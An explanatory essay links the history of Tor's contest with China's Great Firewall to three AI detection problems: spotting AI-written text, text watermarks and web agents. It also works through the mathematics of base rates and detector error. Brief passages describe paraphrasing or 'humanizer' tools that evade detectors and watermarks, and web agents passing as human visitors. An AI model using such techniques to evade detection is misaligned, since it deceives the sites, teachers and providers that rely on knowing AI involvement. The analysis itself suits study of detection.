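# What the censorship-circumvention arms race teaches about detecting AI outputs and agents

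## Network censorship, its evasion and three AI detection tasks

Internet censorship is the deliberate blocking or impairment of access to online resources, and circumvention is reaching those resources anyway. Many governments censor at the border, using equipment that filters connections between the country's network and the rest of the world. People use circumvention tools to disguise their connections to blocked sites, censors learn to recognise the disguises, and programmers change the tools. Researchers and volunteers have documented this contest since about 2008, above all in China, where the national filtering system is called the Great Firewall.

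Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. Teachers and editors want to know whether a language model wrote a text, model providers want to recognise their own models' output, and websites want to know whether a visitor is a person or an AI system operating a browser. As in censorship, a *detector* tries to pick out a target class among innocent items, and an *evader* tries to keep the targets from standing out. Neither term implies that a party is right or wrong, since censors and lecturers checking essays are both detectors.

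### What a border firewall sees

Computers on the internet exchange data in small packets. A *flow* is the sequence of packets that makes up one connection between two addresses. Each packet opens with a header that holds the numerical (IP) addresses of the sender and recipient and a port number, which directs the data to a particular program on the receiving machine. A firewall can easily read the header and check it against a list of forbidden addresses. It can also interfere with the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) contrasts this address-based identification with deep packet inspection, which searches the packet's contents for forbidden keywords or traces of a particular program.

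Encryption hides the contents of a connection, but an observer can still measure the size and timing of its packets. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, also begins with a handshake in which the user's software lists, unencrypted, the ciphers it supports. Programs differ in these details, which can therefore serve as a *fingerprint*, a feature that reveals which software produced something and is often an accident of implementation. In September 2011, Iranian censors identified Tor network servers by the expiry dates on their certificates, the credentials a server presents during the handshake. Tor's certificates expired soon, while those of most commercial servers expired many years later.

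Inspection also costs money. In *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*, Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) note that a censor may be unable to run every test on every packet, and that many systems therefore run a quick, superficial check on a large number of flows, then a slower analysis of the interesting ones.

A user whose destination is blocked needs a *proxy*, a machine that forwards traffic on the user's behalf. According to Fifield (2017), in *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*, a proxy must offer an address that the censor has not blocked and mask both the contents of the traffic and its final destination. The censor then has to find the proxies.

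Tor is a volunteer-run network of such go-betweens. It began operating in 2003 and was designed for anonymity; circumvention was a later use. The software wraps a user's traffic in several layers of encryption and sends it through a few randomly chosen servers, called relays. Each relay removes one layer and can identify only the steps immediately before and after it, so no single relay can connect the user to the site. To choose a path, the software needs a list of relays, which a small group of servers called directory authorities publishes. Anyone, including a censor, can download this list. *Design of a blocking-resistant anonymity system*, a 2006 Tor report by Dingledine and Mathewson, named three easy ways to block the network: block the directory authorities, block every relay address on the list, or recognise Tor's TLS handshake. By then, perhaps ten thousand people a day were using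 Tor from China.

Dingledine and Mathewson proposed *bridges*, relays that stay off the public list and whose addresses users learn a few at a time. Later came *pluggable transports*, separate programs that wrap Tor's traffic in another layer solely to change how it looks from outside. Developers can replace them without changing the rest of Tor.

### Tor and the Great Firewall, 2008 to 2012

The censors started with the simplest method available. In 2008 the Great Firewall began detecting requests to Tor's website and answering them with a TCP reset, a signal that makes a computer drop its connection. *Global minilinks for 2008-06-30* (O'Brien, 2008), a news digest from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reported the block under the heading "Tor Project Blocked in China -- Finally". Tor's supporters set up copies of the site elsewhere and sent out the software by email.

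The firewall next targeted the Tor network itself. On 25 September 2009, days before a politically sensitive anniversary on 1 October, it cut off the directory authorities and, according to the Tor Project's *Tor partially blocked in China* (2009), about 80% of the public relays. It didn't need to analyze traffic, because the addresses were on the public list. Users moved to bridges, which Tor had prepared in 2007, expecting such a block. The Tor Project's *Picturing Tor censorship in China* reported that bridge use grew seventyfold within a week, to more than 10,000 people, though its counts were relative and the absolute number is a rough estimate.

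Bridges shifted the contest from the addresses themselves to how Tor distributed them. Anyone who asked by web or email got only a small set of addresses, and repeated requests from the same network or mailbox returned the same set. Andrew (2010) reported in *tor is blocked in china*, a Tor Project mailing-list message, that censors got around this limit in March 2010 by crawling the whole bridge website and sending requests from about 6,000 Gmail accounts. By December the firewall was blocking new bridges within one or two weeks, although a batch that Tor had released over Chinese social networks in the summer still worked. Fifield calls this way of collecting addresses the insider attack. A channel that gives addresses to any stranger who asks will also give them to a censor posing as one, and disguising the traffic doesn't prevent this.

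Private bridges, passed on by word of mouth, kept working longer, but in October 2011 a user in China reported that these too stopped working within minutes. Wilde, in *Knock Knock Knockin' on Bridges' Doors*, investigated that December by connecting from China to bridges in the United States. Within three minutes of the next quarter-hour, machines with Chinese addresses contacted the bridge and used enough of Tor's protocol to confirm what it was. When Wilde changed only the list of ciphers in the client's opening message, these connections stopped, which is strong evidence that the list had triggered them.

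Tor's cipher list had 28 fixed entries, according to the bug report by asn (2011), *GFW probes based on Tor's SSL cipher list (?)*. A developer who replied on the same ticket, nickm (2011), recalled that Tor had taken the list from a version of the Firefox browser. *How the Great Firewall of China is Blocking Tor* (Winter and Lindskog, 2012) adds that the list had long matched Firefox 3 exactly, but by the time of the probes only Tor appeared to use it. What had been a good imitation of Firefox became a fingerprint for Tor because Tor kept the old list after Firefox changed its own. In June 2012 Tor's developers updated the list to match a newer Firefox.

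The visits are *active probing*, which means contacting a suspected server and judging it by its reply. *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) explains that probing lets the censor resolve cases that inspection leaves ambiguous. The firewall could use the cipher list to flag a possible bridge with little effort and then check the server's reply, so it could avoid blocking servers that merely resembled a bridge.

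Winter and Lindskog measured the system in early 2012 by running a bridge in Singapore and imitating Tor connections to it from a rented server in China. The bridge received 3,295 probes in 17 days. One address sent 51% of them, and the rest came from about 1,600 others. Nearly all of those appeared only once, so a bridge operator could hardly block them all with a list. If a blocked bridge stopped answering probes, the firewall unblocked it after about 12 hours. The rented server could reach only 47 of 2,819 public relays. However, the firewall did not examine Tor connections that stayed within China or came in from abroad, and it missed the cipher list when the list was split across several packets.

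Tor's longer-term answer was the pluggable transport. The first, obfs2, appeared in 2012 and encrypted the entire flow again, including the handshake, so that every byte looked random. Winter and Lindskog could reach none of the 13 obfs2 bridges whose addresses came with the software, but their own private obfs2 bridge worked for hours. The censors had evidently copied the addresses and could not yet recognise the protocol. But obfs2 sent its encryption key at the start of each connection, so an observer who knew the design could remove the added encryption, and by January 2013 the firewall was probing for obfs2 as well. Two successors from 2014, ScrambleSuit and obfs4, respond only to a client that proves it has a secret, which the user receives separately.

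### Disguise and collateral damage

Making a hidden flow look like random bytes is one way to disguise it. *SoK* (Tschantz, Afroz et al., 2016), a survey of 55 circumvention tools and evaluations, sorts the disguises into two strategies. *Polymorphism* aims to make traffic look unlike forbidden traffic by varying a feature, such as packet size, from one connection to the next, so that no fixed signature catches it. *Steganography* aims to make traffic look like allowed traffic by keeping the feature close to values typical of permitted connections. Most tools use both strategies to some degree.

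Which strategy works depends on the censor's rule. Polymorphism defeats a blocklist, which blocks only what is listed. It fails against an *allowlist*, which admits only what is listed, because random bytes resemble no listed protocol. Steganography can pass an allowlist, but it has to imitate a listed protocol accurately. Fifield points out that polymorphism also has a practical advantage, because each ScrambleSuit or obfs4 proxy can have its own pattern of packet sizes and timings, so profiling one proxy doesn't teach a censor to recognise the next.

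Steganography has two methods. *Mimicry* means imitating an allowed protocol without running it, as SkypeMorph did by shaping Tor traffic to resemble a Skype video call. *Tunnelling* means carrying the hidden traffic inside an allowed protocol that is really running, as the Tor transport meek does by sending data through ordinary encrypted web connections to large cloud providers. Dixon and colleagues say mimicry's weakness is its behaviour. A mimic may answer one web request with another, which no real server would do. Tunnelling avoids such slips because real software produces the messages. Fifield finds the distinction of limited use and sees only degrees of fidelity, and a tunnel can still show odd volumes or timing. But the distinction helps predict how a disguise will fail, because a mimic's author must reproduce every quirk of the original protocol, most of which a tunnel gets automatically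 by running it.

Even a perfect imitation of permitted traffic fails if the censor is willing to block the real thing too. That willingness depends on *collateral damage*, the harm done when a detector blocks or accuses innocent traffic, writers or visitors. A government could end circumvention by shutting off the internet, but governments seldom do so for long because businesses and officials depend on it. If the internet stays on, the censor has to separate circumvention traffic from the rest and accept some mistakes. China has never blocked the code-sharing site GitHub for more than a few days, although it hosts circumvention software. Fifield reports that the usual explanation is that Chinese programmers need the site for their work.

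Fifield uses the term more narrowly, for harm that the censor itself suffers. If a block takes down a hundred foreign sites that nobody in the country reads, the censor can ignore the loss. The narrower sense explains behaviour better, since whoever runs a detector has reason to be careful only about harm that affects them. In the AI cases, an institution's error often harms someone outside it, so the wider sense is needed to include that person.

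### Three detection tasks for AI

An *AI-text detector* is a classifier that judges from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Its users are usually schools, publishers and online platforms. The evader wants to pass off a model's text as their own, perhaps with the help of a *rewriting tool*, sold as a "humanizer", which rewords AI text to get it past detectors. A false negative lets the AI text through, while a false positive can get someone who wrote every word accused of cheating. Unlike a network censor, the detector has no address or handshake to check, and AI text resembles human text from the outset because language models learn to write from human prose.

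A *text watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into a model's word choices and can test for with a secret key. The detector is the provider, or anyone the provider allows to run the test. The evader is a user who wants the text without the watermark and may weaken it by editing or paraphrasing. A false alarm again hurts a human author, whose prose happens to match the pattern, and a forged watermark could make the provider seem responsible for text its model never produced. Watermarking gives the detector an advantage that censors lack, since the makers of circumvention tools do not plant a signal in their traffic for the firewall to find.

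The third task is to detect a *web agent*, an AI system that operates a browser to carry out tasks such as comparing prices or filling in forms. The detector is a website, or a company that filters visitors on its behalf, and the evidence is the agent's network activity: its address, its handshake, and the order and timing of its requests. The evader is the agent's developer or user, if they want the site to take the agent for a person. If the detector mistakes people for agents, it shuts out human visitors, such as those with unusual browsers, and the site loses their business. This task is the most similar of the three to the firewall's, but a website is the end point of the connection, so it can read the decrypted requests that a border firewall cannot.

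### Counting errors

Four numbers describe how well any of these detectors performs. The *base rate* is the share of all items that really belong to the target class. *Recall* is the share of target items that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are targets. Suppose that a firewall examines 100,000 flows, of which 1,000 are circumvention:

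| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circumvention flows | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent flows | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All flows | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The base rate is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall is 900 in 1,000, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 990 in 99,000, or 1%. Precision is 900 in 1,890, or about 48%, so more than half of the flagged flows are innocent even though the detector flags only 1% of innocent flows. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class, but precision also depends on the base rate.

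*Accumulation* means combining weak evidence from many items that share an address, account or author. A censor can compute statistics over many connections and keep lists of suspect addresses, and a school can look at a whole term's essays. Accumulation makes detection more accurate when the errors are independent. But an innocent server with an odd handshake, or a student with an unusually regular style, will trigger the same false alarm every time, so the repeated alarms seem to strengthen the case but add no evidence.

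## Theory: rare targets, the cost of false alarms and the limits of telling two sources apart

In the example of 100,000 flows, more than half of the detector's alarms were false, even though it flagged only 1% of innocent traffic. The share of false alarms grows as the target becomes rarer, and the exact relation can be found by simple counting.

### Precision and the base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Correct alarms then make up a share *br* of all items, and false alarms a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision:

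precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose that a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector whose recall is 80% and whose false-positive rate is 1%.

| AI-written essays | AI-written and flagged | Human-written and flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 (one in a thousand) | 8 | 100 | 7% |

False alarms barely change from row to row because people wrote most of the essays in every case, while correct alarms fall in proportion to the number of AI-written essays.

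The same calculation is shorter in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is a target by *r*/*f*, the *likelihood ratio*, which is 80 here. If one essay in a thousand is AI-written, the odds are 1 to 999 before the check and 80 to 999 after a flag, a probability of about 7%. With this detector, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the base rate is above about one in 81. Better recall hardly helps when targets are rare. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the bottom row from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

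Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, points out that people easily misread a detector's output for this reason. A teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as the chance that AI wrote the student's essay, but the number may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look artificial. A probability of authorship has to include a base rate, and a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts has a base rate of 50% built in, which may be far from the rate in the teacher's class.

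The false-positive rate also has to be measured on the kind of text the detector will be used on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of the commercial detector Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when so little AI text was online that nearly every flag was a mistake. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, the detector flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. With these rates, the precision in the top row of the table would fall from 90% to 66% and 24%, respectively.

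Combining detectors can make detection worse if it produces more false alarms. In *Fusion Under Component Failure (2026)*, a study of AI-image detectors, an ensemble had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of one detector used alone. If 1% of images were synthetic, the ensemble's precision would be 13% and the lone detector's 57%.

AI text is no longer rare everywhere. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, although the figure for .gov pages was about 6%. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on applications to an American master's program, and it classified 29% of the essays from 2025 as AI-written. At that base rate, the detector in the essay example would have a precision of 97%. Precision suffers most where targets are rare,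 as circumvention flows are among all network traffic. Wails (2024) measured this effect in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*.

### The cost of misses and wrongful blocks

Whether a precision of 45% is good enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship* (Tschantz, Afroz et al., 2014) models this decision for a censor. A packet is either permitted or forbidden, and the censor can let it through or block it. The model assigns a loss to each of the four combinations, and the censor chooses the action with the lower expected loss, given what it has measured about the packet.

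Let *p* be the probability that the packet is forbidden, *M* the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of a wrongful block, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the packet through has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the censor should block anything that is more likely forbidden than not. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrongful block is nine times as bad as a miss, and falls to 10% if the reverse is true. By the same rule, when one essay in a thousand is AI-written and a flagged essay has a 7% chance of being one of them, the university should punish the student only if it considers a missed AI essay more than twelve times as bad as a false accusation.

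A censor can change its threshold without changing its detector. Tschantz and colleagues observe that China seems to censor more before and during the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square protests, which suggests that missed circumvention harms the government more at those times. Lowering the threshold then catches more circumvention but also blocks more innocent traffic.

The model also includes the resources a censor needs to develop each test, take the measurements and store the results. Checking one packet usually takes fewer resources than tracking sizes and timings over a whole flow, so a tool that imitates a protocol's statistics but gets its error messages wrong can still be caught with an easy test. Under this model, active probing appeals to censors because it causes few wrongful blocks. Tschantz and colleagues built the model mainly from intuition and did not try to estimate any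 of the expenses or losses in it. It can predict which way a censor's threshold will move, but not where any particular censor's threshold is.

Elahi, Murdoch and Goldberg (2014), in *Censorship Resistance*, modelled how the harm a censor suffers from wrongful blocks affects the evader's best strategy. In their game, a distributor of circumvention software spreads its users' traffic over several imitated protocols, and the censor, who can inspect the software, chooses which protocols to block entirely. In one example, the censor minds missing 1.75% of the circumvention traffic as much as blocking 1% of all other traffic. YouTube accounted for 13.25% of traffic in the American survey they used, so this censor would block it only if it carried more than about 23% of the circumvention traffic. A distributor facing such a censor does best to use several protocols, but if the censor will never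 block one of them, the distributor should send everything over that one. Elahi and colleagues also warn that the real harm from wrongful blocks may stay flat up to some limit and then jump, so a censor's past tolerance for them may not predict how it will react to slightly more.

### How far apart two sources are

Moving a detector's threshold reduces either false alarms or missed detections but increases the other. The more the two sources overlap, the worse the best possible trade-off, and a better algorithm cannot remove the overlap. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this overlap to derive a bound on the performance of every possible AI-text detector.

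Suppose that a human source and a model each produce any given text with some probability. The *total variation distance* (TV) between them is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the model's probability of producing a text in the set and the human's. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags form one such set. The model's probability of producing a flagged text is the recall and the human's is the false-positive rate, so at every threshold

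recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV

A plot of recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold is known as the ROC curve. The area under it, abbreviated AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Because the curve can't rise above the limit on recall, or above 100%, adding up the area below those limits yields the bound:

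AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The table shows the best that any detector can do at four total variation (TV) distances. The average error is calculated for equal numbers of human and AI texts. Schnell explains that in this case it cannot be lower than (1 − TV)/2.

| TV | Highest AUROC | Lowest average error | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |
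| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

A detector can have a good AUROC and still be of little use for accusing people of using AI. When the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must miss at least 49% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues note that even at a TV of 0.89, no detector can have both a false-positive rate below 1% and a recall above 90%.

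The bound holds for any two sources, provided that the detector judges a single text. The prediction that detection will become harder as models improve also assumes that better models write text that is statistically closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two small experiments. In one, neural networks of increasing size learned an artificial language of three-token sequences, and the larger networks reproduced it more closely. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with a collection of web text. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they merged the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The distance again shrank as the models grew. However, merging words can only hide differences, so the true distances may have been much larger. The trend also may not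 extend to chatbots, whose makers train them to answer in a particular manner instead of just continuing web text.

The inequality also lets us use a detector's AUROC to calculate a lower bound on the TV between the two sources. Visokay and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for the open Pangram model on RAID, a benchmark made largely with language models from around 2023. This implies a TV of at least 0.65, so overlap between human and AI text was not yet a severe obstacle to detection on that benchmark. It becomes one if an evader can rewrite AI text until it is statistically closer to human text.

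Schnell also argues that human writing has no single distribution. A mathematician proving a lemma, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language use words very differently, and each AI model's output varies with its version and instructions. A general-purpose detector therefore has to separate every plausible human source from every plausible AI source. A large distance between one pair, such as the human and AI texts in a benchmark, does not show that untested pairs are also far apart.

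The distance between the two sources also depends on what the detector can observe. Schnell points out that the examiner in Turing's imitation game can choose each question after hearing the previous answer, and that good questions are those that people and machines answer differently. A firewall gains the same advantage when it actively probes servers instead of passively inspecting traffic, as does a teacher who asks a student to defend an essay aloud. A text watermark increases the distance by altering the model's output beforehand, although other impossibility results limit how durable a watermark can be.

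### More samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but argued that it is too pessimistic for many practical cases, because a detector can often examine several texts from the same source. Their example is a Twitter account that may belong to a bot, where each post reveals little but there can be hundreds of posts to examine.

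Suppose that the best available test flags 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, which corresponds to a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. The test is wrong about a single post 45% of the time. If it judges 100 independent posts from one account and goes with the majority, the error falls to about 16%. It will flag about 55 posts if the account is a bot and about 45 if it is a person, and chance typically shifts either count by about 5. With 400 posts, the expected counts are 220 and 180, chance shifts them by only about 10, and the error is about 2%.

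Chakraborty and colleagues prove in general that if single human and machine texts differ at all in distribution, the distance between collections of *n* independent texts from each source approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. They put the number of texts needed for a given AUROC on the order of 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between single texts, so if models halve their distance to human writing, the detector needs about four times as many texts. In their test of a simple classifier based on word counts, AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when the classifier judged two texts from the same source together instead of one.

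The two papers are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a detector needs to compensate. But an evader who submits one short essay gives the detector little evidence. A longer text helps somewhat because it contains more sentences, though sentences on one topic depend on each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence raises the number required.

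All the samples must also come from the same source. This is plausible for an automated account but less so for a student, who may write one essay alone and get help with the next. The 2023 and 2024 applicants whom Isley and colleagues identified as AI users had an average of 2.32 AI-written essays out of about five. A test that compares "AI wrote all of these" with "a person wrote all of these" would misdescribe most such applicants.

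### When repeated flags count as new evidence

Accumulating evidence can also overcome a low base rate, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. In the essay example, one flag multiplies the odds by 80, so two independent flags on different essays by the same student multiply them by 6,400. If the initial probability is one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999, one flag raises it to about 7%. Two flags raise the odds to 6,400 to 999, a probability of about 86%.

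Unflagged essays are evidence too. The detector leaves 20% of AI essays and 99% of human essays unflagged, so each unflagged essay divides the odds that the student used AI by about five. If a school ignores this evidence and reacts to any single flag, its false-positive rate per student rises as it collects more essays. With 20 essays per student and independent errors, 18% of entirely honest students would be flagged at least once.

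The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that an honest writer who has triggered one false alarm is no more likely than any other honest writer to trigger another. The errors are not independent if a lasting feature of the writer's style caused the first alarm. The next table repeats the calculation for two flags. It keeps recall on AI text at 80% for both essays and changes only the chance that an honest writer with one false alarm gets a second.

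| Chance of a second false alarm after a first | Probability of AI use after two flags |
|---:|---:|
| 1% (independent) | 86% |
| 3% | 68% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 7% |

In the last row, the detector flags the honest writer's second essay as often as it would flag AI text, so the second flag adds no evidence that the writer used AI.

Collecting more essays from each student does not necessarily solve this. Imagine 100,000 students, of whom 100 use AI for everything. Among the 99,900 honest students, 1% have a style that triggers the detector 80% of the time, as often as AI writing does, and the rest trigger it 0.2% of the time. The average false-positive rate is still 1%. After enough essays, the detector can clear nearly all the ordinary writers, but 999 honest students remain whom it cannot tell apart from the 100 AI users. Precision can't rise above about 9%, however much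 they write. The number of samples needed to distinguish AI from human writing in general is not enough to distinguish AI from a particular person whose writing resembles it.

How strongly false alarms cluster varies in practice. Data from Isley and colleagues allow a check, because applicants in their 2022 round had to submit by the day after ChatGPT's release, so almost none could have used it. Pangram, on a setting that also counted partly AI-written essays, flagged 2.8% of essays, and 11.9% of applicants had at least one flag. Each applicant wrote five essays, so about 13% would have had a flag if errors were independent. The actual share was slightly lower because flags clustered, with some applicants getting several. These rates imply that an applicant with one flagged essay had at least about a 7% chance of a flag on any other given essay, compared with 2.8% on average. The estimate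 is rough because there were few flags. Even so, a similar increase in the essay example would put it near the second row of the table, where two flags are still fairly strong evidence.

Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on websites cluster within domains, and they suspect that the detector was reacting to page templates rather than to the writing. Professional editing could similarly cause repeated errors across the papers of an author who always uses the same editor. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic writing and found that professional editing raised scores in some detectors and lowered them in others. However, Wails reports that combining many flows to the same server made detection on real network traffic much more precise.

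A second detector can also provide more evidence, but here too the errors may coincide. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. If the detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged the same essay in at most about three cases, but they did so in 18. Several of them relied, directly or indirectly, on how predictable the wording was, and the essays that all seven flagged had unusually predictable wording.

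Visokay and colleagues got a better result by choosing two detectors that work differently: the open Pangram model, which was trained on labelled examples, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models. Of 1.77 million pre-2022 English pages, both detectors flagged 5,278, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Their misses on AI text overlapped moderately. The open Pangram model's misses overlapped more with those of the company's commercial version, which Visokay and colleagues left out of their estimates to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

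## Laboratory tests of disguised network traffic

To measure how well a disguise works, researchers usually run the circumvention software themselves, so they know which flows are disguised, and record innocent traffic on the network of a university or internet provider. They then count how many flows of each kind a detector flags. One influential early study used no innocent traffic and tested only whether the disguised traffic matched what it imitated.

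### Imitations of Skype and web traffic

By 2013, three new tools were designed to disguise circumvention traffic as traffic a censor would hesitate to block. SkypeMorph and StegoTorus imitated Skype calls, StegoTorus could also imitate unencrypted web browsing, and CensorSpoofer imitated internet phone calls. In *The Parrot is Dead*, Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov (2013) ran the tools alongside the genuine programs and found dozens of ways to tell them apart. Many of these methods required only one session and little computing power.

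Both Skype imitations copied the packet sizes and timing of recorded calls well enough to pass statistical tests of those features. But a real Skype call at the time also used a second connection for control messages, and neither tool opened one. Both also left out a header field that Skype put in every call packet, and StegoTorus, unlike the real program, did not log in or check for updates. The operator of a single Wi-Fi access point could have noticed the missing connection, although the designers had prepared for a censor that analyzes traffic statistics across a whole country.

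A fake control connection would not have solved the problem. When Houmansadr and colleagues dropped a few packets from a genuine Skype call, activity on its control connection jumped. When they closed the control connection, the call ended. To pass these tests, an imitator has to reproduce the way Skype's parts respond to each other and to the network.

StegoTorus also handled errors badly. Its web server replayed recorded replies, so it answered a request for a non-existent page with the success code (200) instead of 404, and it ignored several other kinds of request. StegoTorus hid data in PDF files that lacked the standard table listing a file's contents. CensorSpoofer had a flaw its developers could not repair. It forged the sender's address on its packets so that a call seemed to come from an uninvolved machine. If a censor called that machine, no phone program answered, and CensorSpoofer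 could not reply in its place because the call never reached it.

Houmansadr and colleagues conclude that imitation is fundamentally flawed. The imitator has to match the protocol, its side connections, its reactions to errors and congestion, and the quirks and bugs of one version of one program, while the detector needs only one difference that is easy to check. A partial imitation can even be easier to recognise than ordinary Tor traffic, because spotting Tor by its traffic patterns takes a fairly sophisticated analysis of many flows, while a detector can identify a fake Skype call by briefly examining one flow.

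"The Parrot Is Dead" recommends tunnelling, which means running the real protocol and sending the hidden data through it. FreeWave, for example, sends data as the encrypted voice or video of a genuine Skype call. The hidden data may still produce unusual packet sizes, but a censor typically has to analyze many flows to notice them.

However, one difference is enough for the detector only if innocent traffic seldom shows it, and Houmansadr and colleagues did not measure how often it does. In *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Wang, Dyer and colleagues (2015) repeated two of the tests on real web traffic. Of 10,847 PDF files that people had downloaded on a university network, 43% failed the PDF test, for example because a browser had fetched only part of a file or because buggy software had produced it. The test of web-server errors had far fewer false positives. Only three of 9,320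 popular sites gave the same replies as StegoTorus, a rate of 0.03%.

But the web-server test would have been easy to defeat. Only 73 of the sites gave the full set of standard replies, and 845 shared the most common set. If StegoTorus had copied that set, a censor using the test would also have flagged about 9% of the popular sites. A disguise can therefore work despite its flaws, as long as plenty of traffic that the censor wants to keep has the same flaws.

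### Classifiers tested on campus traffic

Wang and colleagues also built detectors for the disguises that Tor distributed at the time. They generated the target flows by automating visits to 5,000 popular sites, and counted false alarms on about 14 million flows recorded on campus networks between 2010 and 2014. The table shows the best detector for each disguise. The last column gives each detector's precision, calculated with the precision formula, on a network with 1,000 innocent flows for every target.

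| Disguise | Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 target per 1,000 innocent flows |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| obfs3, obfs4 | Random bytes | 100% | 0.2% | 33% |
| FTE | Mimicry of web requests | 100% | 0.003% | 97% |
| meek through Amazon | Tunnelling | 98% | 0.02% | 83% |
| meek through Google | Tunnelling | 98% | 0.006% | 94% |

A randomness test on the first packet, combined with a minimum length, flagged every obfs flow because the obfs transports leave no part of the handshake readable. It also flagged some innocent traffic, including all RTMP flows. RTMP is a video-streaming protocol that begins with 1,536 random bytes.

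Format-transforming encryption (FTE) encodes encrypted data as text that looks like a web request. The web addresses in these requests always had 239 characters and looked unusually random. A test for length alone would have flagged about 15% of genuine requests, and a test for randomness alone about 4%, but a test for both would have flagged only 264 of roughly 10 million.

Meek was harder to detect because it sends Tor traffic over real encrypted web connections. Wang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of simple numerical comparisons, on the first 30 packets of each flow. A meek client repeatedly checks its server for new data, so its flows contain many small packets that carry no data. At least 96% of meek flows had fewer than 18 data-carrying packets among the first 30, while 70% of ordinary encrypted web flows had more than 18.

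The decision trees worked well only in conditions similar to those they were trained in. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested them on the same operating system and network, average recall was 99%. A tree trained on Linux machines on campus had a recall of 52% on Windows machines in a home, and in other combinations the false-positive rate rose to 12%. A censor would have to collect training examples from the kinds of machines and networks its population uses.

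Wang and colleagues suggested that a censor could remove the remaining false alarms by actively probing each suspected server. Winter (2015), in a reply on a Tor mailing list, pointed out that this does not work against obfs4 or meek. An obfs4 server does not respond unless the client has its secret, and a probe of meek's visible address reaches an ordinary cloud service.

### Why tunnels leak

A tunnel hides the contents of its traffic but can still reveal the number, size and order of the packets and how long each answer takes. Diwen Xue, a researcher at the University of Michigan, led three studies that used such leaks to build detectors.

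*OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for OpenVPN, the most popular protocol for commercial virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the provider's server. The researchers criticised earlier detectors for relying on a laboratory dataset with a balanced mixture of VPN and other traffic, and tested their own at an American internet provider that serves a million people. A filter looked for traces of OpenVPN's opening exchange, and a second machine then probed the suspected servers.

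The system detected 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN flows, a recall of 86%. Over eight days it flagged 3,638 flows in the provider's live traffic, and Xue and colleagues found evidence that 3,245 of them were OpenVPN. If that evidence was right, precision was at least 89%. Lantern, a circumvention service that publishes research summaries, puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.0039%, compared with 1.4% to 5.5% for earlier machine-learning detectors. Precision stayed high even though OpenVPN flows were rare, because the system reported a server only if it failed two very different tests.

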